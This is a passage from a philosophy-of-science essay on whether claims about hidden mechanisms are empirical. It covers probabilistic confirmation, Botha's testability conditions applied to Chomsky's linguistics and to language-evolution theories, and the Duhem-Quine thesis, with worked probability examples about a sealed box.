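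Lutz objects that the failure of past criteria makes it only somewhat plausible that no criterion will succeed. Surovell, in *Empirical Significance, Predictive Power, and Explication*, also finds the usual reasons for giving up the search unpersuasive, although he thinks the project has taken too narrow a view of its subject. Church's argument works only against criteria based on what a sentence logically implies. Pruss (2021) notes that Ayer conflated several ideas, including the idea that a possible experience might make a statement *probable*.

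### Support as a change in probability

On the probabilistic version of the view, a claim is empirical if some possible observation would raise its probability. Philosophers call this approach Bayesian when they treat probabilities as reasonable degrees of confidence that people revise in light of evidence. If an observation would raise a claim's probability, the absence of that observation would lower it, so any claim that evidence could support is also one that evidence could count against. Older discussions of confirmability left this consequence obscure.

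Let H be the claim and E a possible observation that is neither certain to occur nor certain not to. P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. By the rules of probability,

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

Since P(E) and P(not-E) add up to 1, the present probability of H is a weighted average of its probability after E and its probability after not-E, so it lies between the two. E would therefore raise the probability of H exactly when not-E would lower it.

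In the example of the sealed box with the lamp, let H be the claim that the box contains a powered chip, and let E be the result that a magnetometer on the lid registers a field while one switch is down. Suppose H has probability 0.3. The magnetometer sometimes misses a weak field, so if there is a chip, it will register a field with probability 0.9. Wiring elsewhere in the room can also produce a field, so if there is no chip, it will still register one with probability 0.5.

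- The probability of registering a field is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.
- If the instrument registers a field, the probability of a chip rises to 0.27 / 0.62, or about 0.44.
- If it registers nothing, the probability of a chip falls to 0.03 / 0.38, or about 0.08.

In this example, the negative result would be more informative than the positive one, but it would not refute the claim, because the instrument might have failed to detect the field. Popper dealt with that possibility by making falsification depend on auxiliary hypotheses, whereas here the calculation includes the doubt about the instrument.

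The probabilistic criterion also satisfies Hempel's requirement that if a claim is empirical, its negation is too, because whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its negation by the same amount.

### What this concedes to Popper

Evidence can support a claim only if some possible evidence would count against it. People who treat every possible failure as compatible with their theory therefore cannot cite its successes as evidence for it.

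On this view, an empirical claim need not be refutable, because a result can count very slightly against a claim without refuting it. Suppose someone gives the claim that some sequence of Latin couplets summons the Devil a probability of 0.3, and thinks that, if it is true, a given recital has a one in a million chance of working. A success would raise the probability to 1, and a failure would lower it from 0.3 to about 0.2999998. Because there are endless verses to try, no finite number of failures need bring it to zero. Popper complained that this criterion makes the claim empirical, but his positivist friends were entitled to call it empirical and almost certainly false.

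Popper had also pointed out that Carnap's measure gives such existence claims a probability of 1 in an infinite universe. On that measure, a successful recital cannot raise the probability of the claim about the couplets, so the claim is no longer an example of one that evidence could support. On any measure that allows a successful recital to raise the claim's probability, a failed recital must lower it.

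The same point creates a problem for defenders of confirmability when they consider laws. If a law starts with a probability of zero, as it does on Carnap's measure, no number of favourable instances can raise that probability. They therefore need a measure that gives laws an initial probability above zero, and Popper denied that any such measure was justified. The proof applies only if theories can have probabilities, so it cannot persuade someone who rejects such probabilities altogether.

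Evidence can also count against a theory without refuting it in more advanced cases. Lutz cites several philosophers who have argued that, once inductive reasoning is allowed, evidence can disconfirm a theory even if everything the theory strictly implies about observable matters is true.

### Norton on the strength of support

The rules of probability do not determine how likely an observation is if a given claim is true. Someone could declare that the lamp is more likely to be on if the Absolute is lazy, and the state of the lamp would then be evidence about the Absolute. This is Berlin's objection with a probability in place of the added premise. Answering it requires asking what reason there is to believe that the lamp and the Absolute are connected in this way.

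Norton thinks that no general formula can answer such questions. He thinks strong inductive support distinguishes good science, and that judging its strength takes detailed knowledge of the field. The support need not be numerical. For example, a great mass of evidence supports the conservation of energy, but he thinks it futile to assign the law a probability.

On this view, proposals fall along a scale of evidential support, from well-established theories such as the periodic table to refuted ones such as the ancient chemistry of earth, air, fire and water, and they move along it as evidence comes in. For most of its history, atomism was a speculation about things too small for anyone to detect, and Norton says this made it unfalsifiable. He thinks it would have been clumsy to class it with the invisible spirits of nineteenth-century séances. Newton's physics and the flat-earth theory have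 both been falsified, but Newton proposed his with the full support of the available evidence, while the nineteenth-century flat-earthers proposed theirs in defiance of it.

Norton argues that too much respect for falsifiability has distorted how scientists present their work. In 2008 the US National Academy of Sciences published a defence of evolutionary theory that gave great prominence to *Tiktaalik*, a fossil it could describe as a successful prediction. Most of the evidence for evolution is of another kind. Biologists collect fossils, date them by the rocks they lie in, compare DNA sequences, and ask what history best explains these findings.

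He also repeats an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach that Popper could not do without induction. To refute a theory, scientists must accept an observation report, and since no report is certain, they take an inductive risk in accepting it. Popper had compared this step to a jury reaching a decision. But a jury is supposed to have reasons for its verdict, and it is hard to see what the scientists' reasons could be if the evidence never makes a report more likely to be true.

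Like his objection to falsifiability, Norton's argument is more about what makes good science than about what makes a claim empirical. A new claim about a mechanism may be empirical and have no support, because nobody has looked for any yet. His discussion of proposals that "no evidence can touch", such as universes parallel to ours that never affect it, is more useful for deciding what is empirical. He doesn't count these proposals as responsible empirical science, though he thinks it uncharitable to group them with crank theories. The probabilistic criterion also excludes them, since no observation would change their probability.

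### Claims tacked on to a confirmed one

A falsifiable theory stays falsifiable when someone adds an idle part to it, and Hempel noticed that Ayer's revised rule also allows such additions. If the rule admits "All swans are white", it also admits "All swans are white and the Absolute is perfect". The problem remains when confirmation is defined in terms of probability. Suppose someone adds to the claim about the chip that an undetectable spirit watches over the box, gives the spirit a probability of 0.5, and agrees that it has no bearing on the chip or the magnetometer. The combined claim still gains support when the magnetometer registers a field.

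| Claim | Before the reading | If there is a field | If there is no field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The box contains a powered chip | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| A spirit watches over the box | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

One reply is that the evidence does not support the claim about the spirit, whose probability stays at 0.5 whatever the instrument registers. The combined claim becomes more probable only because its other part does, and evidence for a combined claim is not automatically evidence for each part. This reply avoids the objection's worst consequence, that evidence for anything would be evidence for everything.

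Some defenders of the probabilistic view add that the combined claim gains less probability than the claim about the chip alone, about 0.07 compared with 0.14. In general, the gain is multiplied by the probability of the irrelevant addition. But this difference depends on measuring support by subtraction. Dividing the new probability by the old one instead gives both claims the same 45 per cent increase. On either measure, the combined claim remains less probable than the claim about the chip alone, so the reading gives no reason to add the spirit.

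Both replies still allow the combined claim to count as empirical, so one still needs Botha's comparison of the theory with and without the addition. In terms of probability, this means taking the original theory for granted and asking whether any further observation would change the probability of the addition. When the addition is the spirit, no observation would change it.

The imagined brain recording might provide confirming evidence for Chomsky's last step. But if finding the electrical pattern would make the claim about the speaker's mind more probable, looking for the pattern and not finding it must make the claim less probable. How much less depends on how likely the pattern would be if the unpronounced clause were in the mind, and Chomsky's proposal gave no way to estimate that.

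## The view that an empirical claim must be testable in principle

Botha developed his own answer by criticising Chomsky, who had written that an empirical theory must be falsifiable in principle. Botha argued that Chomsky, in his work on language, collected evidence for his claims about the mind without asking what would count against them.

### Chomsky's two methods

Botha saw one sign of this in Chomsky's comparison of linguistics with astrophysics. Chomsky imagined an astronomer who has worked out from sunlight what happens inside the Sun, and a critic who asks how the astronomer knows that the theory is true. The astronomer can repeat the evidence and the explanation, or look for more direct evidence by detecting neutrinos, particles that the Sun's nuclear reactions release and that escape from its interior. Chomsky added that even this evidence would not be conclusive, because no empirical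 evidence is. He thought that linguists were in the same position, and that when someone challenges their claims about the mind they "can do no more than repeat the evidence" and the explanation.

Chomsky had taken the example from John Bahcall and Raymond Davis's 1976 article about their search for solar neutrinos. Botha went back to the article and found a different attitude. Bahcall and Davis's observations disagreed with the accepted theory, and they wanted to find out whether the astronomy or the physics was at fault, not to answer a sceptic. They called the neutrino experiment "crucial" for the theory, and they would have gained nothing by repeating the evidence from sunlight.

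This shows that Chomsky chose an awkward model, but an analogy is weak evidence of how someone works. Botha's better example comes from Chomsky's linguistics. In 1977 Chomsky and Howard Lasnik proposed several "filters", rules that exclude certain strings of words as ungrammatical. One filter excludes "He left is surprising", where English requires "That he left is surprising". Chomsky and Lasnik observed that this filter would make listening easier. In their account, listeners take a string that could stand alone as a sentence, such as "he left", to be the main clause. The filter excludes sentences in which they would be wrong. The observation seems to support the filter, because it connects a rule of grammar to how people process speech.

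Another of Chomsky and Lasnik's filters excludes "I like very much John", where other words separate the verb from its object. This filter probably does not save listeners from any misunderstanding. Chomsky and Lasnik remarked that it was different in kind from the others, but they did not consider whether the difference counted against it. Botha thought they should have, and he was right at least about the logic. If learning that a filter helps listeners would make it more credible, learning that it does not help them must make it less credible, though perhaps only slightly, since a grammar could well contain some rules that do nothing for listeners.

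### Three conditions

Botha wanted linguists to make empirical claims about the mind, and his *Testability Condition* requires such claims to be testable in principle. He described testability as "neutral" between falsifiability and confirmability, which suggests that a claim could meet the condition by being either falsifiable or confirmable.

He admitted that "testable in principle" means little until someone explains what it involves. Philosophers had debated this for decades, and he did not try to settle it. He offered three minimal conditions as examples because many scholars seemed to accept them in some form.

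The *Test Implication Condition* requires a claim to be clear enough to have precise test implications. Suppose someone says that the sealed box with the lamp contains a device that understands its switches. Nobody has said what a device must do to understand a switch, so no measurement would bear on the claim, even if we opened the box and measured everything in it, and even if the person making the claim were willing to give it up.

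Botha thought that Chomsky's claims about the mind failed in this way, because Chomsky had not said what a "computation" or a "representation" would be as a part of a mind. Chomsky had compared his claims about innate grammar with work on vision by the neurophysiologists Paul Grobstein and Kao Liang Chow. Many neurons in the visual part of the brain respond best to lines at a particular angle. Physiologists can test whether a property of these neurons is innate by recording from them with microelectrodes in rabbits and cats too young to have opened their eyes. Botha could find no comparable procedure for testing the claim that children are born with the rule about islands.

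Chomsky thought that language could not be investigated directly because researchers cannot ethically perform on people the experiments they perform on cats. Botha replied that the ethical question arises only after someone has said what the experimenters would be looking for.

The *Data Condition* requires that it be possible in principle to compare a claim's test implications with data of an appropriate type. The claim that another universe, which never affects ours, contains a box just like this one with a powered chip inside fails this condition, because no reading from there could ever reach us. It fails even though the claim is clear, since we know what a magnetometer on the lid of that box would register, and nobody is making excuses for it. For claims about the mind, Botha also restricted which data are appropriate, and excluded the data that a claim was originally proposed to explain.

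The *Protection Condition* says that nobody may protect a claim from refutation in objectionable ways. Suppose someone says the box contains a powered chip and agrees that a chip would produce a field at the lid. Whenever the magnetometer registers nothing, this person says the box must have blocked the field at that moment, but gives no other evidence that it did. The claim has a precise test implication and there are plenty of data, but its defender never lets the data count against it. In 1979 Botha called the question of which forms of protection are objectionable "highly intricate" and left it aside.

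The Protection Condition covers two different faults. If the excuse is part of the claim, which then becomes "There is a powered chip, and the box blocks its field at moments that nobody can otherwise identify", no reading follows from the claim and it already fails the Test Implication Condition. If the defender adds the excuse only after a bad result, the original claim is as testable as before and the fault is in the defender's conduct. Popper kept these faults apart by treating falsifiability as a matter of logic and the ban on evasion as a rule of method. Botha's wording, however, makes a claim's empirical status depend partly on how people treat it.

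### Whether the conditions are neutral

Botha (1978), in *Protecting General-Linguistic Hypotheses from Refutation*, had already used almost the same list for the narrower purpose of explaining what makes a hypothesis about all human languages *refutable* in principle. According to Botha, such a hypothesis needs clear content with precise test implications, empirical data to compare with them, and no built-in devices that protect it from refutation.

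The longer study of 1979 supports the same conclusion. Early on, Botha presents the conditions as criteria for being "falsifiable in principle", and he says in a note that they contain the essence of Popper's position. In summing up the chapter, he says his conditions on evidence are meant to make claims about the mind falsifiable. He calls testability neutral only once, in the passage that introduces the Testability Condition.

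The origin of the conditions matters because they do not work equally well for both sides. A claim that strictly implies observations, given its auxiliary hypotheses, is already as falsifiable as any claim about a mechanism can be. Hempel's claim about an unknown chemical element fails the Test Implication Condition because it does not imply that anyone will find the element in any particular place. Defenders of confirmability count this claim as empirical, so a neutral condition would not reject it at the first step.

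The Protection Condition is one-sided too. It forbids people to shield a claim from bad results, but none of the three conditions forbids them to count every result as a good one. Someone might say that a field at the lid is evidence of a chip, and that the absence of a field is evidence of an especially well-made chip. The second statement violates the Protection Condition only because it explains away a failed prediction, not because it claims extra support. This gap is surprising, since Botha's complaint was that Chomsky handled support carelessly.

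Later in the same chapter Botha adds a *Falsificationist Condition*, under which linguists should judge the value of external evidence, such as evidence from speech processing or the brain, "primarily with reference to the context of refutation". He praised the linguist Joan Bresnan for working in this spirit. Bresnan wanted a grammar that could operate inside a realistic model of how people use language, and she accepted that a grammar that could not do so might be wrong as an account of the mind.

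Botha's reason was that an argument from a false prediction is deductive, while an argument from a true one is not. He conceded that nobody can conclusively refute a theory of any complexity, so he claimed only that refutation is less inconclusive than support. But the form of an argument does not determine how much a result should change anyone's mind. With the magnetometer in the previous section, a negative result was more informative than a positive one. With a different instrument, the positive result can be more informative. Suppose the instrument detects the chip's field only half the time but gives a false alarm in only one of a hundred trials without a chip, and the probability that a chip is present is again 0.3 before the test.

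| Result | Probability of a chip afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| The instrument registers a field | 0.96 |
| The instrument registers nothing | 0.18 |

Here a positive result nearly settles the question, but a negative one leaves it open. The same is true of the experiments on young animals. If neurons in a kitten's brain already respond to lines at particular angles before its eyes open, the kitten cannot have acquired this response by seeing. If they do not yet respond this way, the response may still be innate and appear later, as teeth do. Valuing the experiment mainly for its power to refute would therefore undervalue it.

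### Why Botha used Popper's standard

Botha was not a committed follower of Popper. He presented the 1978 paper at a Vienna round table on linguistics as an empirical science, where he played devil's advocate. After several pages criticising linguists for protecting their hypotheses, he questioned the standard he had been using. He pointed out that refutability is the mark of scientific rationality only on Popper's account, that other accounts exist, and that philosophers and historians had found serious faults in Popper's. He concluded that whether generative grammar is empirical is not an "obviously profound" question, because someone could answer it correctly and understand the field no better than before.

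A year later he called Chomsky's claims about the mind nonempirical by much the same standard. The two positions are compatible, because in 1979 he wanted to remove a conflict between the method Chomsky and his followers professed and the theories they produced. He said again that Popper's account had real defects, but argued that these were a problem for the linguists who had adopted it. He also remarked that finding faults in a philosophy of science is much easier than constructing a better one.

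His verdict works as a charge of inconsistency against Chomsky, who had said that his theory was falsifiable in principle. A linguist who never accepted that standard can ignore the part of the verdict that depends on it, but would still have to answer the complaint that no evidence, favourable or unfavourable, bears on the claims about the mind in particular.

### What a neutral version would require

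Hempel's idea of testability in principle is closer to neutral, because it concerns which findings would be favourable to a statement and which unfavourable, without ranking them. His example in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966) was a formula for how far an object near the Moon's surface falls in a given number of seconds. Nobody could yet drop anything there, but the formula specified exactly what they would find if they did. Hempel's wording is less helpful with the box in another universe, because we can say which readings from it would be favourable, although nobody could ever obtain them. Botha's Data Condition excludes the box more plainly.

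To make Botha's conditions neutral, one would have to broaden test implications to include observations that a claim makes more or less likely, as well as those that strictly follow from it. The claim about the unknown element would then pass, since finding a sample is more likely if the element exists. One would also have to apply the Protection Condition to support as well as refutation, so that people who count a result in favour of a claim must be able to say which result would have counted against it. The Data Condition could stay as it is. One could replace the Falsificationist Condition by judging each piece of evidence by how much it should change a reasonable person's confidence.

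But a version that is neutral in this sense is the same as confirmability. As the probabilistic argument showed, if evidence could support a claim, evidence could also count against it, so "open to a test that could count for or against it" describes exactly the confirmable claims. If Botha's conditions instead require strict test implications, they select roughly the falsifiable claims. Testability in principle therefore does not pick out a third class of claims between the other two. The conditions are more useful for diagnosing what is wrong with a claim, because a vague claim, a claim that no data can bear on and a claim whose defender keeps making excuses need different remedies.

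### Slezak's defence of Chomsky

*Synthese* published Botha's study in 1980. The philosopher Peter Slezak (1981) replied in the same journal with *Language and psychological reality*, arguing that the criticisms of Chomsky rested on misunderstandings. Botha (1982) responded with *On How Not to Argue about Chomskyan Mentalism*, a fifty-page paper that often quotes Slezak, usually unkindly.

Slezak argued that Botha had failed to see that the critic who asks the astronomer whether the reactions in the Sun are real is a parody of people who ask linguists the same kind of question. He compared the critic to a man who sees a steam locomotive for the first time, listens to a full account of the fire, the steam and the wheels, and then says that he understands everything except where the horse goes. The only possible reply is to repeat the explanation. Scientists accept that the things their best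 theories postulate are real, and Slezak thought that linguists needed no further justification for doing the same.

Botha replied that this does not fit what Chomsky wrote. Chomsky allowed that the astronomer might be dissatisfied with the evidence from sunlight and look for something more conclusive, which would make little sense if the question were silly. Linguists also do not automatically treat the rules of a grammar as parts of a mind. Platonists accept the rules without treating them as mental, and other linguists take them to describe a social or cultural reality. When a grammar can be read in several ways, someone who chooses the mental reading needs evidence that bears on that choice.

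Botha could also cite Chomsky. In 1980 the philosopher Gilbert Harman criticised Chomsky for equating the truth of a theory with the reality of what it describes. Chomsky conceded the error and accepted that a theory can be true of its domain and still leave open whether what it describes is physically or psychologically real. This concession considerably weakens Slezak's defence. If a grammar can be right about which sentences are grammatical and still leave open whether it is in anyone's head, a linguist cannot show that it is in someone's head just by repeating the evidence that it is right about the sentences.

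Slezak had a better argument about Chomsky's remark that he was not yet proposing "actual mechanisms" in the brain. Botha had therefore written of "nonactual mechanisms" and wondered how they could exist. Slezak called this expression Botha's own confused invention. He took Chomsky to be describing actual mechanisms abstractly, much as one can describe a computer's program without describing its circuits.

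Botha granted that the expression was unfortunate but said his argument did not depend on it, because linguists still could not tell whether something they found in a brain was an instance of wh-movement. He also questioned the comparison with computers. The philosopher James Moor had argued in 1978 that the line between software and hardware depends on the person drawing it. To someone programming in Fortran, the machine-language programs underneath are in effect part of the hardware, but to the engineer who wrote them they are software. Moor added that a program stored in a computer is itself physical. Botha asked what these points would mean for a grammar and a brain.

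These are fair questions, but an abstract claim can still be testable. "Whatever is in the box, no current flows in it while either switch is down" is an abstract condition on an unknown mechanism, and someone could test it with a magnetometer without knowing whether the box contains wire, chips or something else. Stating only abstract conditions is therefore not a fault in itself, but Chomsky did not say what observations would distinguish a mind that meets his conditions from one that does not.

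Botha also argued that a Platonist can accept all the evidence that Chomsky required linguists to use. He considered this argument independent of his first and said that Slezak did not discuss it. His charge was that linguists had no evidence of the right kind at all, which he distinguished from the familiar point that a theory always goes beyond its evidence. That point is true of every interesting theory in science and is no criticism of any of them.

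Slezak said that neurological data were increasingly relevant to linguistics, citing the study of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Botha answered that Slezak had not said which data bore on which rule, or what assumptions would connect them. He quoted the neuropsychologist John Marshall, who wrote in 1980 that nobody had any principled idea of how the brain codes language. This criticism concerned the state of the science at the time, so later research could answer it. Botha's demand for evidence that a Platonist could ignore but a mentalist could not is more durable, and Slezak's reply, as Botha reports it, does not meet it.

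### Theories of how language evolved

In the 1860s the Société de Linguistique de Paris banned papers on the origin of language, a subject that had attracted much speculation and little evidence. When researchers returned to the subject in the 1990s, many hoped to make it respectable by insisting on testable theories. Botha (1999) examined how well they had succeeded in *On the Testability of Theories of Language Evolution*.

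Researchers who agreed on little else about the evolution of language accepted that an empirical claim must be testable in principle. Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that natural selection had shaped human language, and they said that specific proposals of this kind were testable "in principle and practice". Their critic Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini called their explanation "irrefutable", which he meant as an insult. Botha observed that people in the field used "testable", "refutable" and "falsifiable" interchangeably, without explaining what testability requires.

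He first asked whether it was clear what the theories were about. Pinker and Bloom sometimes wrote of the evolution of "language" and sometimes of "the language faculty", "grammar" or "the cognitive mechanisms underlying language". Contributors to a 1996 conference in Edinburgh described language as a skill, an activity, a capacity of the species, "a sort of contract" and "a gigantic meta-task". A claim that language appeared suddenly might be true of a capacity in the brain and false of an activity that people gradually took up. Until its author says which they mean, nobody can derive a precise test implication from the claim, which is the fault the Test Implication Condition was meant to catch.

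He then asked what evidence could bear on the theories. Brains do not fossilise, so some researchers study endocasts, which are casts of the inside of a skull. Wendy Wilkins and Jennie Wakefield, who used endocasts in a theory of how the brain became ready for language, reported in 1995 that only 40 to 50 endocasts of fossil hominids were available and that most were incomplete. Researchers also need several steps to get from an endocast to language. They infer the pattern of the brain's folds from bumps on the cast, then the brain's anatomy from the folds, then what its parts did from the anatomy, and finally whether the hominid had a capacity for language. Each step needs a theory that connects one kind of fact with the next, and several of these theories are disputed.

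Botha repeats an example from the primatologist Richard Byrne of how such an inference can go wrong. Researchers made a computer model of a Neanderthal's vocal tract and concluded that Neanderthals could not have produced the full range of modern vowels. When researchers applied the same technique to chimpanzees, it implied that chimpanzees cannot make some sounds they actually make.

Pinker and Bloom hoped to avoid these problems by using evidence from living people. They assumed that our ancestors must have differed genetically in grammatical ability, since natural selection needs differences to work on. In support, they pointed out that people today differ in how they use grammar, and that some grammatical disorders are inherited. Botha objected that these facts about people living tens of thousands of years later bear on our ancestors only if one assumes that this kind of variation is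 much older than we are.

He also asked whether Pinker and Bloom would have given up the assumption if the modern data had turned out differently. If not, he argued, it was hard to see how they could call it testable. His 1979 conditions did not require that evidence be able to count against a claim as well as for it. This requirement applies to anyone who cites evidence for a claim, including Chomsky and Lasnik when they noticed that one of their filters made listening easier.

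Botha was less careful, however, with the words "in principle". He called the theories untestable in principle when their terms were unclear, but he also thought that researchers could fix this by defining the terms and working out the connecting theories. So his verdict applies to the theories as stated, and a better statement could reverse it. He also said that a theory is non-empirical if nobody can in practice obtain any of the evidence that would bear on it. By that standard, Hempel's formula for falling objects on the Moon would have been non-empirical until progress in rocketry made it possible to measure how things fall there. It is better to leave practical obstacles out of the definition, as Botha had done in 1979. If every relevant trace of early language has disappeared, a theory about it may be a poor research project, but the missing evidence could still have supported or contradicted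 it.

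## Whether a single claim can be refuted on its own

Popper, Carnap and Botha disagreed about which claims evidence can bear on, but they all judged claims one at a time. The fourth view is that evidence bears only on groups of claims. If so, whether a claim about a mechanism is empirical depends on which other claims are tested with it, and a failed prediction never forces anyone to give up that particular claim.

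### Duhem's argument

The French physicist Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of a 1906 book, that physicists can never test a hypothesis by itself, because they need auxiliary hypotheses to predict an observation from it.

1. If H and A are both true, O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore H and A are not both true.

Nothing in this argument tells the physicist whether to give up H or A.

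One of Duhem's examples concerns polarised light, in which the vibrations keep to one direction. Physicists could identify a "plane of polarisation" for such a beam, but they disagreed about whether the vibrations were parallel to this plane, as Franz Neumann thought, or at right angles to it. Otto Wiener made a polarised beam interfere with its own reflection from a glass plate. If Neumann was right, a photographic film should have recorded light and dark bands. It recorded none, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong.

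But Wiener had also assumed that the kinetic energy of the vibrations measures the light's intensity. Henri Poincaré pointed out that if their potential energy measures it instead, the result is compatible with Neumann's view. In electromagnetic theory, light has an electric vibration at right angles to the plane of polarization and a magnetic one parallel to it, so neither side was quite right.

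Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor cannot dissect a patient and has to work from symptoms that affect the whole body. Duhem thought physiologists had an easier time than physicists because they could cut a nerve and see which movements an animal lost. But he conceded that they also rely on physical theory as soon as they use an instrument such as a galvanometer.

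Pierre Duhem denied that an experiment could decide between two theories once and for all. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem argued that this result counted against Newton's whole system, including his assumptions about how water attracts the projectiles, and that physicists could have built another projectile theory to fit it. He also argued that the experiment did not prove the wave theory, because light might be something nobody had imagined. Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in quanta gives some support to both points.

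Duhem thought it could be unreasonable to keep a theory even when logic did not compel a physicist to give it up. Jean-Baptiste Biot, for example, had defended the projectile theory with one correction after another, but he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem thought Biot would have lacked "good sense" if he had held out longer.

The law of multiple proportions in chemistry causes the most trouble for judging claims singly. It states that when the same elements form different compounds, the amounts that combine are related by whole numbers. Carbon dioxide contains twice as much oxygen for each gram of carbon as carbon monoxide does. Duhem pointed out that no measurement could contradict this law, because every measurement has a margin of error and some ratio of whole numbers always lies within it. A chemist who measured 1.937 instead of 2 could say that the ratio was 1,937 to 1,000.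 Any criterion that judges the law alone would therefore exclude it as untestable. Yet the law is a foundation of chemical theory, and Duhem held that chemists could abandon it along with that theory if the theory as a whole stopped fitting the facts.

An analysis can count against the claim as chemists usually state it, with "small whole numbers". But someone has to decide how small is small enough, and chemists expect small numbers because, in the rest of the theory, a few atoms of one element combine with a few of another.

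### Quine's extension

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) extended the argument to all beliefs, including those of mathematics and logic. He rejected the idea that each statement has its own range of possible experiences that would make it more or less likely to be true, which threatens confirmability as much as falsifiability. He wrote that statements face experience "only as a corporate body" and that the unit of empirical significance is "the whole of science".

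Quine concluded that people can hold any statement true, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street can keep believing there are some by claiming to have hallucinated, or even by changing the laws of logic. He also concluded that no statement is immune to revision. For example, some people had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics.

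Quine thought some statements are closer to experience than others. If people looked for brick houses on Elm Street and saw none, they would almost certainly give up the statement that there are brick houses there, because that disturbs their other beliefs least. He described this closeness as a loose association that reflects only which statements people are likely to revise in practice. He called physical objects, forces and atoms "posits", which people accept because they make experience simpler to predict. A hidden mechanism would also be a posit, but further from experience than a house.

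Gillies separates what philosophers often call "the Duhem-Quine thesis" into two theses. Duhem's is that experiments in physics cannot refute a single hypothesis on its own. Quine's extends to all knowledge and adds that people can always save any statement they choose. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem never held the second view and that it does not follow from the first. That seems right. If a car will not start, the driver may not know whether the battery or the starter motor is at fault, but it does not follow that she could keep maintaining that the battery works whatever further tests showed.

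### Theories that live with anomalies

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos imagined a physicist who uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet. The planet strays from that path. The physicist suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it, and astronomers spend three years building a telescope large enough to find the second planet. They don't find it. He suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, but a satellite finds no cloud. He then suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, and the process continues. He never has to give up Newton's theory, because it predicts the planet's path only if nothing else is affecting the planet, and no one can check the whole universe for other influences.

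Lakatos therefore judged series of theories, which he called *research programmes*. A programme has a hard core of claims that its members agree to keep, such as Newton's laws, and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when a prediction fails. It is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. Otherwise it is *degenerating*. The programme in the story would be degenerating, because none of the physicist's several new predictions succeeds.

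Lakatos's historical example was Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts by about 0.012 degrees per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In a 1971 passage quoted by Botha, he observed that most physicists did not treat this as a refutation, but shelved it as a problem to solve later or offered ad hoc solutions. He thought that the best scientists generally behave this way and that some of the most admired programmes had "progressed in an ocean of anomalies". If this behaviour broke Popper's rules, Lakatos took that as evidence against the rules.

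The physicists had good reason to be patient. Uranus had also strayed from its predicted path, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Newton's theory implied an unseen planet must be. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made that prediction, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for it without success, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with general relativity. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit was evidence against Newton's theory, but nobody could tell that for more than fifty years.

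Lakatos's standard does not specify when to abandon a research programme. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, notes that Lakatos conceded that any hard core could be defended "progressively". A degenerating programme may recover, so its members can always ask for more time.

Norton points out that the claim that Vulcan exists, with a specified mass and orbit, was falsifiable, but its consequence that Newton's theory can somehow explain Mercury's motion was not. Astronomers rejected Vulcan after looking for it because they trusted their telescopes and knew where to point them. They could not reject Newton's theory so easily, since it did not specify what else might be in the solar system. Claims about mechanisms can be of either kind. "There is a powered chip in this box" is like the claim about Vulcan, while "Some grammar in the mind explains these judgements"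 is more like the claim that Newton's theory can somehow explain Mercury's motion.

### Two arguments for dropping the question

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that philosophers should stop looking for a line between science and non-science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*, he held that scientific methods are too varied for all sciences to share a feature that everything else lacks. Laudan called the question "both uninteresting and, judging by its checkered past, intractable", a passage Pigliucci quotes to disagree with it. Laudan wanted people to ask how good the evidence for a claim is instead of whether the claim is scientific.

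Creationism illustrates his point. In 1999 the US National Academy of Sciences said that creation science "cannot be meaningfully tested". Creationists replied that biologists could refute them by describing a realistic series of steps by which a bacterium's rotating motor could have evolved. In 2008 the Academy described such a series, and Norton remarks that this treated the creationists' claim as falsifiable. Critics do better to call such claims false or unsupported than untestable.

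Work on the demarcation problem declined after Laudan's paper and later revived. According to Boudry's *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, philosophers increasingly agree that no single criterion separates science from everything else. Some now look for a cluster of typical features, none of them essential. Sven Ove Hansson thinks a general definition is still possible if supplemented with criteria for each discipline.

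Laudan's argument is more convincing about whole fields than about single claims. Astronomy, linguistics and medicine may share no method that every pseudoscience lacks, but we can still ask what evidence would count for or against the claim that a speaker's mind contains an unpronounced clause. Laudan himself advises looking at the evidence for a claim, which is possible only if some evidence bears on it.

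Botha had reached a similar position in 1978. He denied that the question of whether generative grammar is empirical is "obviously profound", because a rational person could doubt that answering it would significantly increase our understanding of the subject. He relied partly on Lakatos, who had listed three alternatives to Popper's account of scientific rationality, none of which treats refutability as the mark of rationality.

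Botha added that he had not defended the stronger theses that refutability should play no role in scientific rationality, or that it is completely pointless to ask whether generative grammar is empirical. His reason for rejecting the second was that Chomsky and Morris Halle had written in 1968 that explicit grammars are valuable because people can find out what is wrong with them, whereas a mere list of examples is not "refutable". Linguists who accept Popper's standard therefore have to explain why they protect their hypotheses so thoroughly, and those who reject it have to explain why they want to make refutable claims.

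He also considered the objection that he had discussed only protection from refutation, and that it might be more useful to ask what data are available. He replied by asking whether there was any good reason to think so. His own work a year later provided one, because by asking which data could distinguish a grammar in the mind from a grammar as an abstract object, he found a specific gap in Chomsky's argument that would matter on any account of scientific rationality.

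### Dividing the blame

Probability theory can spread the blame for a failed prediction unevenly. Suppose a scientist gives the hypothesis H a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis A a probability of 0.6, and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that the prediction cannot fail if both are true, and has a 0.5 probability of failing otherwise.

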